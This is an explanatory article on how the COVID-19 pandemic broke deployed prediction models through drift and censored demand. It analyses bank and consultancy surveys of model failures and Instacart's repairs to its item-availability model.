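# How the COVID-19 pandemic broke deployed prediction models

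## What deployed models assume, and what changed in March 2020

A prediction model is a program that estimates an unknown outcome from data about similar past cases. By 2020 shops used such models to forecast sales and order stock, card companies to pick out fraudulent payments, lenders to score applicants, and airlines to set fares. A model is deployed when its predictions feed live decisions like these. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to close shops, schools and borders within a few weeks, and people changed what they bought and how they travelled. Deployed models in all of these trades became less accurate or useless because firms had fitted them to earlier behaviour.

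### From past cases to live decisions

A supermarket chain might want to predict how many packs of toilet paper each shop will sell tomorrow. Its analysts choose the outcome to predict, called the label, which here is the day's sales. They also choose the inputs: the weekday, the price, sales over the past week, and whether a promotion is running. From the chain's records they build a table of past days, each with its inputs and the sales that followed. The period the table covers is called the training window. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its average error on the recorded sales as small as possible.

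Before launch, analysts test the model on days they kept out of the fitting. With sales data, the training days and the test days should each form an unbroken run of time, according to *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021), a study of online customers in Austria. The test days therefore usually come straight after the training window. Once live, the model makes a prediction for each new case from current inputs, and a rule turns the prediction into an action, such as an order to the warehouse. The true outcome arrives later, and this label delay is a day for toilet paper but can be a year or more for a loan. Every few weeks or months, the analysts refit the model on a window that has moved forward to include the newest outcomes.

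A deployed model assumes that tomorrow will resemble its training window. This assumption isn't written in the code but follows from how the model is fitted. Fitting minimizes the average error over the cases in the window, and that average carries over to next week only if next week brings the same mix of cases and they turn out the same way. Testing on held-out days gives little protection, because those days come from the same period. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, describe the result as a model of the world as it was when the model was formed. In travel pricing, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, name the same assumption and treat the pandemic as a case that violated it. The Austrian study relied on the assumption explicitly, projecting the growth from 2018 to 2019 onto 2020 and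 treating the gap between the projection and the recorded figures as the effect of the pandemic.

### Shift, drift and regime change

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

P(X) is how often each situation occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is in a given situation. A model of the kind above estimates P(Y|X) from cases that occurred in the proportions given by P(X).

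*Distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. A retail chain that fits a model to sales in its shops and then applies it to online orders has a distribution shift from the first day, even without a pandemic.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. Such a shift can still make a model less accurate. Suppose a grocer's model predicts the size of each online order, with an average error of 5% for regular customers, who place 90% of orders, and 30% for newcomers, who are rare in the training data. The overall average error is 7.5%. If newcomers come to place half of all orders, it rises to 17.5%, even though both groups shop as they did before.

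In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), changes. A household that used to buy one bag of flour a month now buys four, on the same weekday, at the same price and from the same shop, so the inputs are familiar but the old prediction is wrong. Webb and colleagues describe an older disagreement about which kind of change matters more. Some researchers gave priority to changes in P(Y|X) because they force a model update. Others answered that changes in P(X) also matter because they can make once-rare cases common, as in the grocer's example.

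A *regime change* is an abrupt and lasting change in the process that produces the data. Webb and colleagues call a drift abrupt if the passage from one stable state to the next takes no longer than a limit the analyst sets. Their example is a market crash, as opposed to a recession, which unfolds slowly. They call a very short-lived new state a blip, as when an online store's sales jump on Cyber Monday, a discount day, and then return to normal. A regime change lasts longer than a blip. For example, a sandwich shop by the station goes through a regime change when offices close and it loses its weekday lunch trade for a year. An analyst can measure how abrupt a change is within days, but has to wait to see whether it lasts.

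Sources differ on whether regular seasonal change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats it as part of the concept, whereas Webb and colleagues class it as a cyclical kind of drift. Under either definition, a retailer's model handles Christmas if its training window contains a Christmas and its inputs include the date, which is one reason analysts like windows of a year or more.

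Papers define "concept drift" differently. *Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for detecting drift, uses the term as this section does above, for a change in P(Y|X), and calls a change in P(X) "data drift". Webb and colleagues, and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. A firm that reported "drift" in 2020 could therefore have meant a change in either P(Y|X) or P(X). The pandemic fits both descriptions. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) gives it as an example of a changed P(Y|X), while Garg and colleagues looked for both kinds of change among one airline's customers.

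### Spring 2020 in dates and figures

The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Italy had just locked down the whole country, and the United Kingdom followed on 23 March. By mid-April most American states had shelter-in-place orders, as Fox News reported at the time.

Shopping changed even earlier. Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, reports that in the week of 12–18 April the ten most common searches on Amazon.com were all for masks, disinfectants and paper goods. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego had dropped out of the list within days. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, the change began at the end of February, and COVID-related products filled the top ten in several countries in less than a week, first in Italy, and later in the United States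 than in Spain, France and Canada.

Travel fell the most. US airlines carried 3.0 million passengers in April 2020, down 96% from 76.1 million in April 2019, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020). In March, when restrictions began partway through the month, passenger numbers were down 51% from a year earlier.

Government support changed household finances at about the same time. In the United States, the CARES Act, which became law on 27 March, sent most adults up to $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and let borrowers with federally backed mortgages postpone their payments. Lenders' models had long used job loss and missed payments as evidence about each other, but the two were no longer related in the usual way.

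The Census Bureau (2020) put online sales at 16.1% of American retail in the second quarter of 2020. According to Axios' *A quantum leap for e-commerce* (2020), the share had been 11.8% one quarter earlier and grew as much in three months as in the previous five years. eMarketer's *US Ecommerce Sales Grew by Nearly a Third in Q2* (2020) reported from the same official data that online sales rose 31.8% between the two quarters while total retail sales fell 3.9%. By those figures, sales outside the online channel fell by eight or nine per cent. A forecast of all retail spending would have been off by only a few points, while separate forecasts for websites and for shops would have been off by much more, in opposite directions. Most deployed models work at a finer level than total spending, down to one product in one shop.

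The jump in the online share of retail sales in spring 2020 seems to have brought several years of growth forward, after which the old trend caught up. The share was 16.0% in the second quarter of 2024, and CME Group (2024) noted that only spring 2020, by then revised to 16.4%, had been higher. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) gives 17.9% for the third quarter of 2026. If the share had kept to its earlier pace of 4.3 points in five years, it would have reached about 15.5% by mid-2024 and 17.4% by the third quarter of 2026, within half a point of the actual figures. This comparison is rough, because the Bureau has revised the series since 2020 and a straight line is a crude guide. CME Group instead reads the record as a habit that the pandemic entrenched. A retailer who treated the jump as a new rate of growth would have been badly wrong, as would one who expected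 the share to fall straight back to 12%.

### Four ways to break a model

These events could damage a model by four routes, and a single model could suffer from several at once.

The pandemic gave some models inputs outside the range seen in training. Until April 2020, the month with the fewest airline passengers in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' records, which go back to 1974, was February 1975, with 14.6 million. April 2020 had about a fifth of that. An airline model that used last month's bookings as an input had no past case close to the new value, and its output depended on the type of model. A linear model extends its straight line, sometimes to absurd results such as negative demand. A model built from decision trees groups the new case with the closest old ones and returns their average, so a shop that has never sold more than 180 packs in a day will never get a forecast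 above 180. Neither output comes with a warning that the input was outside the training range unless someone has built a separate check.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. It is harder to spot than a strange input because each input can look normal. *New behaviors derail old training*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a sudden run of orders for power tools and gardening supplies could set off a fraud alert before the pandemic but was ordinary shopping under lockdown. Often the cause is something the model's designers left out. Matissa Hollister, a professor of organisational behaviour, wrote for the World Economic Forum in 2020 that a disruption on this scale can make factors outside the algorithm important (*Here's how to check in on your AI system*). Supermarkets had no column for "schools closed" in their tables, and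 adding one would not have helped, because the entry would have been "no" on nearly every day of the training period and the model could have learned almost nothing from it.

A label's meaning can change while its name stays the same. Suppose a shop promises delivery in two days and records any later parcel as late. In March its deliveries slow down and it lengthens the promise to two weeks. A parcel that arrives on day five was late in February but is on time in April, so a model that predicts late parcels has a new target. Some textbooks count this as a change in P(Y|X), which is formally correct. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, for example, uses the term concept shift when the definitions of labels change. But the label can change without any change in the parcels or customers, and then an analyst who looks for the cause in their behaviour will not find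 it. Similarly, a lender may record a borrower who is paying nothing as up to date because the two have agreed on forbearance, a pause or reduction in payments.

Sales records leave out customers who find the shelf empty and leave without buying, so recorded sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller. Statisticians call the missing part censored demand. In ordinary years it is a minor problem for most household goods. In March 2020, toilet paper and bottled water ran short even at Amazon, where algorithms built on billions of past sales and deliveries handled most of the logistics. According to Gizmodo Australia, these products had never run out there before.

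Refitting a model on recent cases helps when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, because those cases contain the new relation. But when the label has changed its meaning or sales went unrecorded, refitting can make predictions worse, because the newest records are the misleading ones.

### A forecast when demand triples

Even where the records are sound, a model takes time to catch up, and one of the simplest forecasting methods shows how much. An exponentially weighted average keeps a running estimate of daily demand and moves it a little towards each new day's sales:

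new forecast = a × today's sales + (1 − a) × old forecast

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and each day counts only 1 − a times as much as the day after it. If a product sells 100 units a day, the forecast is 100, and demand jumps to 300 and stays there, the forecast is 200 units short on the first day. Each update then multiplies the gap by 1 − a, so after n updates it is 200 × (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Days after the jump | Gap with weight 0.1 | Gap with weight 0.5 |
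|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 180 | 100 |
| 2 | 162 | 50 |
| 4 | 131 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.2 |
| 22 | 20 | 0 |

The gap takes 22 days to fall below 20 units with a weight of 0.1, and 4 days with a weight of 0.5. The total shortfall over the catch-up is 200/a, where a is the weight, or 2,000 units for the slow forecast and 400 for the fast one.

That calculation assumes that the shop sees the full demand of 300. If it instead stocks each day's forecast plus a fifth and sells out, the till records only 120 units on the first day. The slow forecast rises to 102, the shop stocks a little over 122 the next day, and the forecast climbs by only 2% a day until there is enough stock to meet the real demand. On these assumptions, the slow forecast needs 55 days instead of 22, and the fast one 12 instead of 4. Censored demand more than doubles the delay in both cases because the forecast limits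 the sales the shop uses to correct it.

The fast forecast is noisier in calm times. If daily sales vary independently around a steady mean with variance σ², the variance of the weighted average settles at σ² × a/(2 − a), a formula that Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives by adding up the squared weights. For a weight of 0.1 this is 0.053σ², and for 0.5 it is 0.333σ², about six times as much. Plain averages over 19 days and 3 days would have the same variances, which shows roughly how much history each forecast uses. If the product's daily sales have a standard deviation of 20 units, the slow forecast has a standard deviation of about 5 units around the true mean of 100, and the fast one about 12. A buyer who orders two weeks' stock at a time multiplies that error by fourteen, to about 64 units with the slow forecast and 162 with the fast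 one, on an order of 1,400.

So a forecaster choosing a weight has to trade off reacting to noise against reacting late to real change. In the example, the slow forecast's squared error is about 157,000 higher than the fast one's over the jump and about 112 lower on each calm day, so the two come out even if a jump of this size happens once every 1,400 days, or a little under four years. Before 2020, few toilet paper sellers would have expected demand to triple that often. Edward Gardner's 1985 review of the method, as TIBCO's *Exponential Smoothing* summarises it, found that practitioners usually recommended a weight below 0.30, although a large 1982 forecasting study had often got its best results with higher weights. Gardner recommended estimating the weight from the data. That is sensible, but data from steady years contain no jumps that would favour a fast forecast, so the estimate tends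 to be low.

Larger models face the same choice through the length of the training window. A long window averages out noise and covers the seasons, but it also keeps February's customer data in the training set well into the summer. Hollister said that for systems that update continuously, gradual updating will not be enough after a large change, and that learning new rules takes large amounts of new data, which did not yet exist in the first weeks of lockdown. She also doubted that the new buying patterns were stable enough to be worth the expense of modelling for stock models. Some firms accepted the noise, including the grocery-delivery company Instacart, which shortened its training window. Others kept their slow models and used monitoring statistics to decide when a person should step in.

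## Surveys of how many models got worse

In the summer of 2020, a central bank, a consultancy and a financial data company each surveyed firms about whether the pandemic had made their models worse. The percentages they published range from 19% to 72%. Much of the difference comes from who answered and what the questions counted.

### Twenty-six banks

In August 2020, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority sent banks and insurers a voluntary questionnaire about machine learning and data science. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the answers of 26 banks, 17 of them British and nine of them foreign banks operating in the UK. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew left out the six insurers that replied because they judged them too few to represent their sector. The 26 banks included all of the largest deposit-takers and held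 around 88% of UK bank assets, so the survey covers most of the banking industry by size despite the small number of answers.

One question asked what "issues (opportunities and challenges)" a bank's existing applications had met as a result of Covid. It listed ten items, including model performance, hiring and data supply, and a bank could mark each effect as positive or negative and as small or large. Around 35% of the banks, or nine of 26, marked a negative effect on model performance. One bank more or fewer would change that figure by almost four percentage points.

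Each bank gave a single answer for all its models, so a bank with one troubled model and a bank with fifty could give the same reply. The grades "small" and "large" are the only measure of size. Bholat and colleagues warn that the answers do not show how much the problems affected the banks' finances, and call for more research on how much the affected models mattered.

The questionnaire did not ask banks why performance had suffered, so the Bank's staff offered their own explanations, both plausible. In December 2020 they wrote that the likely cause was rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which had forced banks to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones. Two months later, the Bank of England's short post *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) gave the likely cause as a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic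 data or historical predictors alone.

The banks' plans give some indirect evidence of how badly the pandemic affected their models. Half of the banks rated machine learning and data science as more important to their future than before, and none rated them as less important. Some commentators had expected that interest in AI might collapse, partly because models built before the pandemic might no longer be relevant. About 35% of the banks said that the pandemic had made them more willing to take risks with such projects. Banks that had suffered ruinous model failures would probably have answered differently. But the surveyed banks also had new reasons to automate, including a surge in customer enquiries and in applications for government-guaranteed loans, and those reasons could have outweighed considerable disappointment with the old models.

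### The companies that earned most from AI

McKinsey's *Global survey* (2020) was online, international and open to all industries. Between 9 and 19 June 2020, 2,395 people answered it, and 1,151 of them said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or manufacturing. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP to correct for uneven response rates. The respondents came from every specialty and level of seniority, and some of them must have known their company's models only second-hand.

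The figures on failing models come from a small part of this sample, the respondents who credited AI with at least 20% of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes in 2019. McKinsey called their companies high performers. Of these respondents, 32% said that models in marketing and sales had misperformed since the crisis began, 21% said so for product or service development, and 19% for service operations.

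There were few such respondents. An adjoining exhibit, on changes in AI investment, includes 81 of them and 949 from other companies. The number behind each percentage was probably lower still, since McKinsey asked about each function only where the company used AI in it. Thirty-two per cent of 81 is 26 people. Even in a random sample of 81, the margin of error would be about ten points either way for a result of 32%, and nearly nine for results of 21% and 19%. The difference between product development and service operations is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the higher figure for marketing and sales is only suggestive.

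McKinsey gives no matching percentages for the other companies, but it says that high performers saw more misperformance than companies that got less value from AI. Respondents were also generally more likely to report misperformance if their companies had adopted more AI capabilities. The 32% is therefore not the rate for all AI-using companies, which was presumably lower.

### What Refinitiv's 72% counts

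Refinitiv, which sold market data to banks and investors, conducted 423 telephone interviews between 29 June and 14 August 2020 and published the results that October as *The Rise of the Data Scientist*. According to Basar (2020), in *COVID-19 Increases Investment In AI/ML*, the interviewees included 260 data scientists and 118 quants, who build mathematical models for trading and investment. Basar reports that in the second quarter of the year the pandemic had a negative effect on "72% of firms' models", 12% of firms declared their models obsolete, and 15% were building new ones.

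Press reports differed on what the 72% was a percentage of. *COVID-19 pandemic deals body blow to quant models, study shows* (2020), a wire story in Business Recorder, gives it as the share of model-based investors whom the pandemic hurt. *Research Puts Data Scientists and Machine Learning at Heart of Business Strategy*, in A-Team Insight, gives it as the share of firms that said their models had suffered. The company's own wording is ambiguous. In *New Refinitiv research reveals machine learning is maturing in finance*, West, the head of its research unit, wrote of "72 percent of firms' models", which can mean either 72% of all the models or the models at 72% of the firms.

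The second meaning is much more likely. To calculate a share of models, Refinitiv would have needed each interviewee to count the firm's models and those that had got worse, and no account of the survey mentions such a count. The two companion figures, 12% and 15%, are shares of firms. "Investors" is too narrow, because The TRADE's *Buy-side lags behind sell-side in adoption of machine learning and artificial intelligence* reports that 281 respondents came from the sell side, meaning the banks and brokers that sell trading services, and only 120 from asset managers. Strictly, 72% is the share of interviewees who said that the pandemic had harmed their firm's models. If several interviews came from one large bank, its problems were counted several times. West's article also gives 72% as the share of participants who called machine learning a core part of their strategy, so the figure could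 refer to either result in a secondary account.

The 12% who declared models obsolete are the closest any of the three surveys comes to measuring severity. If all of them also belong to the 72%, about one in six affected firms had given up on models they were using, and the rest presumably repaired theirs or put up with them. Refinitiv blamed a lack of agility in adding new data sets as conditions changed. Refinitiv sells data sets, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the explanation agrees with Hollister's point that relearning needs data that did not yet exist in the spring. The wire story in Business Recorder instead emphasized that the models had relied on stable correlations between asset classes, which had broken down.

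| | Bank of England | McKinsey | Refinitiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2020 | August | 9–19 June | 29 June–14 August |
| Who answered | 26 banks in the UK | At most about 81 people at high-performing companies | 423 people at financial firms worldwide |
| What they reported | Negative effect of Covid on model performance | Models misperformed since the crisis began | Models harmed by Covid |
| Result | Around 35% | 32%, 21% and 19%, by function | 72% |

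### From firms to models

The three results can't be combined into one meaningful share, because the first (35%) counts banks, the second (32%) counts people answering about one department, and the third (72%) counts people answering for a whole firm. Their plain average is 46%, and their average weighted by the number of answers is about 64%.

Chance does not explain the gap between the Bank's figure and Refinitiv's. If the Bank's 26 respondents were a random sample, nine positive answers would be compatible with a true share of about 19% to 54%, well short of Refinitiv's 72%. The surveys covered different uses of models. Refinitiv's interviewees worked in trading and investment, where a model's errors show up within days or weeks, while the banks also used machine learning for customer service, money-laundering checks and credit. The August 2020 questionnaire came too early for banks to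 know whether their loan-loss models had got worse, because lenders find out much later whether borrowers default.

The larger problem is that a firm could answer yes because of a single model that got worse. If each of the 26 banks ran ten models, the nine affected banks (35%) could have had anywhere from nine to 90 models that got worse, or 3.5% to 35% of all 260. If each of Refinitiv's firms ran 25 models, 72% of firms answering yes would be consistent with anywhere from about 3% to 72% of models getting worse. If big firms ran more models than small ones, the true share could lie outside these ranges.

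The size of a firm's collection of models also affects how likely the firm is to answer yes. If each model has a chance p of getting worse, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n models gets worse is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Models per firm | Firms with a worse model, if p is 2% | Firms with a worse model, if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 8 | 15% | 34% |
| 25 | 40% | 72% |

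If each model independently had a 5% chance of failing, about 34% of firms with eight models would have at least one failure, close to the Bank of England's result. For firms with 25 models, the share would be about 72%, matching Refinitiv's. The real numbers of models per firm are unknown, but these examples show that two surveys can differ this much even when models fail at the same rate in both.

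The formula understates how connected the failures were. In 2020 one change, such as the closure of shops, affected many models at once. When a firm's models fail together, the same number of failures affects fewer firms, so a given percentage of affected firms implies that a larger share of models failed. If all or none of each firm's models failed, and firms had equal numbers of models, 72% of firms would mean 72% of models.

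### Why heavy users report more failures

The same arithmetic helps explain why McKinsey's high performers reported more trouble. A company that earns a fifth of its profits from AI is likely to have more models within its marketing department than a company that has just begun using AI, so there is a greater chance that at least one of them went wrong. Using AI in more functions cannot have raised the percentage for any one function, because McKinsey asked about each function separately and only where the company used AI.

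Heavy users also monitor their models more closely. In McKinsey's survey, 53% of respondents at high performers said that their organisation tracked the performance of its models to improve results over time, against 29% of other respondents. Similarly, 45% of the high performers and 15% of the others said that they knew how often models needed updating and refreshed them by clear criteria. If models failed equally often in both groups and only the companies tracking performance noticed, the high performers would report failures 1.8 times as often. The real effect of tracking must be smaller, because companies can notice some failures without it, such as when a shelf is empty or a warehouse is full of unsold suitcases.

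A third possibility is that the high performers' models did fail more often. Companies that rely on AI may use it for harder tasks, such as predicting how one customer will respond to one offer, which depends on habits that the pandemic changed. Models misperformed most often in marketing and sales, where their predictions are also most directly about customers. The published figures are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the other two.

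If tracking affects how much harm is reported, a low figure can be a sign of poor monitoring, including in the Bank of England's survey. Bholat and colleagues report that smaller banks were making more use of models and data from outside suppliers. They warn that a bank finds such models harder to understand and monitor because the knowledge of how they work lies outside the bank. Some of the banks that reported no harm may have been unable to detect it.

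### Ordinary decay

Models also get worse in ordinary years, which is why firms refit them. A survey can therefore separate the effect of the pandemic only if it also has a figure for normal times. As the table above shows, if 2% of models got noticeably worse in an ordinary half-year, 40% of firms with 25 models would have at least one such model. A result of 72% for those firms would then be less than double the normal figure. For firms with a single model, the normal figure would be 2%, so even a modest result in the summer of 2020 would be well above normal.

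McKinsey, the Bank of England and Refinitiv had each run a survey of AI before the pandemic, but none of them published an earlier percentage for models that had got worse. McKinsey compares adoption and risk management in 2020 with its 2019 results. Bholat and colleagues use a 2019 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, to describe how widely banks used machine learning. Refinitiv compares its interviewees' use of data with that of 2018.

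The surveys differ in how they treat ordinary model decay. McKinsey's figures cover misperformance *since* the crisis began, so they include models that would have got worse anyway. The Bank asked about effects *as a result of* Covid, and Refinitiv's results also concern harm from the pandemic, so respondents to those two surveys had to judge for themselves how much of the decline was ordinary decay. A data scientist with good monitoring records could do that reasonably well. An executive who knew only that sales had collapsed and the forecasts had been wrong would probably blame the pandemic for all of it.

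A chart of daily errors would help respondents tell a model that loses a little accuracy every month from one that fails suddenly in the third week of March. None of the surveys asked for such a chart, or for error rates before and after the pandemic began. The Bank's staff wrote in a 2021 post that tests at a single point in time were not enough and that firms needed more continuous monitoring.

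The surveys show that many firms noticed trouble with at least one model in the first months of the pandemic. They did not measure what share of all deployed models lost accuracy, how much they lost, or how long the loss lasted. Measuring this would have required a list of the models in use at each firm, the error of each one before March 2020 and for many months afterwards, and a matching record from an ordinary year. Fewer than a third of McKinsey's respondents outside the high performers said that their organisation tracked its models' performance, which means many companies could not have supplied those numbers.

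## Stock, demand and delivery models: what companies reported

The 2020 surveys recorded that models had got worse but did not measure by how much. A few companies described particular models in more detail. Most of these models forecast demand, set stock orders or predicted what a shopper would find on the shelf.

### From forecast to order

An ordering system starts with a forecast of daily demand. Multiplying it by the lead time, the number of days between an order and its delivery, gives the amount the shop expects to sell while it waits. Sales vary from day to day, so the system adds a reserve called safety stock:

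safety stock = z × standard deviation of daily demand × √(lead time in days)

The factor z sets how much risk of running out the shop accepts. If demand follows a bell curve, a z of 1.645 gives a 95% chance that stock lasts through the wait. The square root comes from assuming that days are independent. Busy and quiet days then partly cancel out, so demand over four days has only twice the standard deviation of one day's demand. The system places an order when stock falls to the reorder point, which is the expected sales during the lead time plus the safety stock.

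Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of toilet paper a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and waits four days for a delivery. Its safety stock is 1.645 × 20 × 2, or 66 packs, and its reorder point is 466. If demand triples on the day it places an order, the 466 packs last about a day and a half, and the shelf then stays empty for nearly two and a half days. A jump that large is realistic. Delve's *How AI can tame pandemic panic buying*, an article from McGill University, cites retail data in which sales of some products doubled or tripled from mid-March 2020.

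Over those four days customers want 800 packs more than the forecast, and the safety stock covers 66 of them. Raising z hardly helps, since even a 99.9% target adds only 58 packs. The formula fails because panic buying raises demand every day, so the excess grows in proportion to the lead time instead of its square root. Lead times also lengthen when suppliers fall behind. The table shows what the shop would need if deliveries took nine days and sales also became more erratic.

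| | Ordinary weeks | Panic buying |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily demand | 100 | 300 |
| Standard deviation of daily demand | 20 | 60 |
| Lead time in days | 4 | 9 |
| Expected demand during the lead time | 400 | 2,700 |
| Safety stock | 66 | 296 |
| Reorder point | 466 | 2,996 |

Even a shop that gets these numbers right causes problems for its supplier. Suppose each order also covers ten days of expected sales, so that the shop normally orders 1,000 packs at a time. With 466 packs left and the new figures in its system, it orders 2,530 to reach the new reorder point and 3,000 for the ten days, or 5,530 in all. Sales have tripled, but the supplier receives an order five and a half times the usual size. Operations researchers call this the bullwhip effect. If demand is back at 100 a day when the goods arrive, the shop does not need to order again for seven weeks. The supplier's records then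 show a collapse in demand, although customers are buying as they did before the panic.

### Empty shelves in the training data

The shop's sales records also distort its next forecast. Suppose the past 30 days consisted of 22 ordinary days, three days of panic buying with sales of 300 a day, and five days with an empty shelf and no sales. Recorded sales average 103 a day, almost exactly the old forecast, although customers wanted an average of 153. The standard deviation has risen from 20 to 77, which nearly quadruples the safety stock. A system that uses these records will forecast ordinary demand and hold a large reserve. That will be too little stock if the panic continues, and more than the shop needs if demand returns to normal.

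In *Post-script—Retail forecasting*, a pandemic supplement to their review *Retail forecasting* (online in 2019), Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2021) advise retailers to mark such periods as uninformative. This means excluding the zeros from closed stores and empty shelves, and the panic purchases that came before them. In the example above, that leaves the 22 ordinary days, which give a forecast of 100. That forecast is right if the panic has ended, but only a third of true demand if it hasn't.

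The forecaster still has to judge which changes will last. Fildes and colleagues contrast olive oil, whose promotions sold enormous amounts early in the pandemic and probably never would again, with face masks, for which they expected higher demand to continue for years. They also note that customers made fewer trips and bought more on each one, so demand became lumpier even in stores that stayed open and stocked. They write that planners' judgement inevitably replaced model forecasts for many products in the first phase.

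### Instacart's availability model

Instacart customers order groceries through an app, and workers the company calls shoppers pick the items off the shelves of other companies' stores. Because Instacart holds no stock of its own, it uses a model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a given product in a given store. Shoppers supply the model's labels by marking each ordered item as found or not found.

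*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), a *Fortune* article, draws on an interview with Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director. It reports that the metric Instacart used to check this model fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020. Customers who used to buy toilet paper only occasionally were clearing the shelves of it, along with wipes, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese, and the app kept offering products that the stores no longer had. By 9 June the metric had recovered to about 85%.

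Vanian's wording leaves it unclear whether the metric was the share of ordered items that shoppers found or the share of predictions that proved right. The first seems more likely. In *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview on Instacart's website, chief technology officer Mark Schaaf said the number of ordered items found had dropped by nearly 30%. He dated the drop to the beginning of March, about two weeks earlier than Vanian. If the metric was the found rate, some of the fall came from empty shelves. Even a model that correctly gave every item a 61% chance of being found would have sent shoppers to look for many missing products, unless Instacart had hidden those products from customers. But the predictions also got worse. Instacart wrote in a later blog post that the gap between predicted and actual availability had widened because its model had trouble keeping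 up with changing stock.

A drop of this size meant that far fewer customers received everything they ordered. If each item in a ten-item order is found independently, the chance of getting all ten is 48% at a found rate of 93%, 20% at 85% and less than 1% at 61%. Real shortages come in clusters, so the actual share of complete orders would have been higher. Instacart later found that customers whose orders were complete were twice as likely to order again as those with a low found rate. It also found that the effect was stronger for new customers, and the pandemic had brought it a great many of them.

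Rao's team made three changes to the model. One was to shorten the training window. Vanian reports a cut from several weeks to at most ten days, while Schaaf reports a cut from 30 days to one week, and in some cases three days. Either would have helped. Ten days after a fall from 93% to 61%, a plain 30-day average is still 82%, while a ten-day average is already 61%. But shorter windows also make estimates noisier. If shoppers look for a product twice a day in one store, an estimate of 61% has a standard error of about 6 points with 30 days of data, 11 points with ten days and 20 points with three. A real model can reduce this noise, but not remove it, by using data from similar products and stores.

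The team also scored the items more often. Scoring runs the model on fresh inputs to get new probabilities but doesn't change the relations it has learned. Vanian reports that Instacart went from scoring every three hours to every hour. Schaaf said that the company had doubled the rate to once every 60 minutes, which implies two hours before. A later post by Instacart puts the old schedule at every two to four hours. The interval probably varied, and the two interviews may each describe part of the range.

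The third change was to the model's hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before fitting, such as the number of decision trees. Vanian does not report which settings changed or how much each of the three repairs contributed. He notes that the model may have worked well on its old data while becoming less accurate in use.

Between March and June, Instacart also let more than 350 retail chains send their purchase limits to its app, removed products that were probably out of stock from search results, and put warning badges on others. Stores also had three months to refill their shelves. The rise from 61% to 85% therefore reflects the new model settings, the app changes and the better supply together. To separate these effects, Instacart would have had to keep the old model running on a sample of orders, and neither Vanian nor Schaaf mentions such a test.

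Hiding products has a side effect similar to censored demand. Schaaf's example was baking yeast, which dropped out of search results in early April when Instacart expected stores not to have it. While a product is hidden, customers can't order it, so no shopper looks for it and the company receives no new label from that store. If yeast returned to the shelf, the model would have no evidence of it unless the store reported the delivery.

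Instacart's delivery models failed for a different reason. The company used a series of them to forecast orders, estimate how many it could handle and send out shoppers. Schaaf said that queues outside stores and frequent changes to opening hours had thrown them all "out of whack". The capacity model depended on how quickly people shopped at each location, and past shopping times were too short for a store with a queue at the door. Orders were also growing by about 20% a day in March. Instacart began recalculating every two minutes, twice as often as before, but published no error figures for these models.

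### What Instacart built afterwards

Instacart first added adjustable thresholds on top of its availability model, because retraining the model for each new shortage was too slow. The app offers a product only if its estimated probability of being in stock is above a limit, which staff can set by retailer, place or category. Raising the limit during a shortage means that shoppers find more of what customers order, but it also hides some products that are in stock. The best limit changes while the model catches up.

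The company then replaced the model with one that combines estimates from three time spans, which avoids choosing a single training window. A general score gives the usual chance of finding a product, based on 7 to 180 days of data. For bananas, a week of records from one store may be enough, while a rare product may need six months of records from the whole country. A second component uses data from the past half-day to 30 days to predict how far the estimate should move from the general score. A third uses the latest report on the product. For example, if a shopper has just found an empty shelf, it estimates from past restocking times how soon the product will return.

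The new design also reversed part of the 2020 repair. In the spring of 2020 Instacart began scoring more products more often, but it later decided that scoring hundreds of millions of items every few hours was too expensive and unnecessary. It now updates the busiest items, about 1% of the total, every hour and the rest once a day. Instacart says that this cut computing costs by about 80% and gave better results in a live experiment, but it gives no accuracy figures. It wrote in one of its two later posts that the old model "struggled to keep pace" and in the other that it had "delivered satisfactory results". Both posts were public presentations of the new system, and the first ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

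### Suppliers and stores

In May 2020, Heaven reported in *MIT Technology Review* that bulk orders had broken the predictions of an automated stock-management system at a company that supplied sauces and condiments to retailers in India. The bullwhip effect is a likely reason for the failure. Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, a consultancy the company had turned to for help, said the system had never been trained on such a spike. His explanation is plausible, but Heaven doesn't name the company or give the size of the orders or the cost of the errors. Heaven attributes many of the failures in the article to businesses that had bought machine-learning systems but had no staff who could maintain them.

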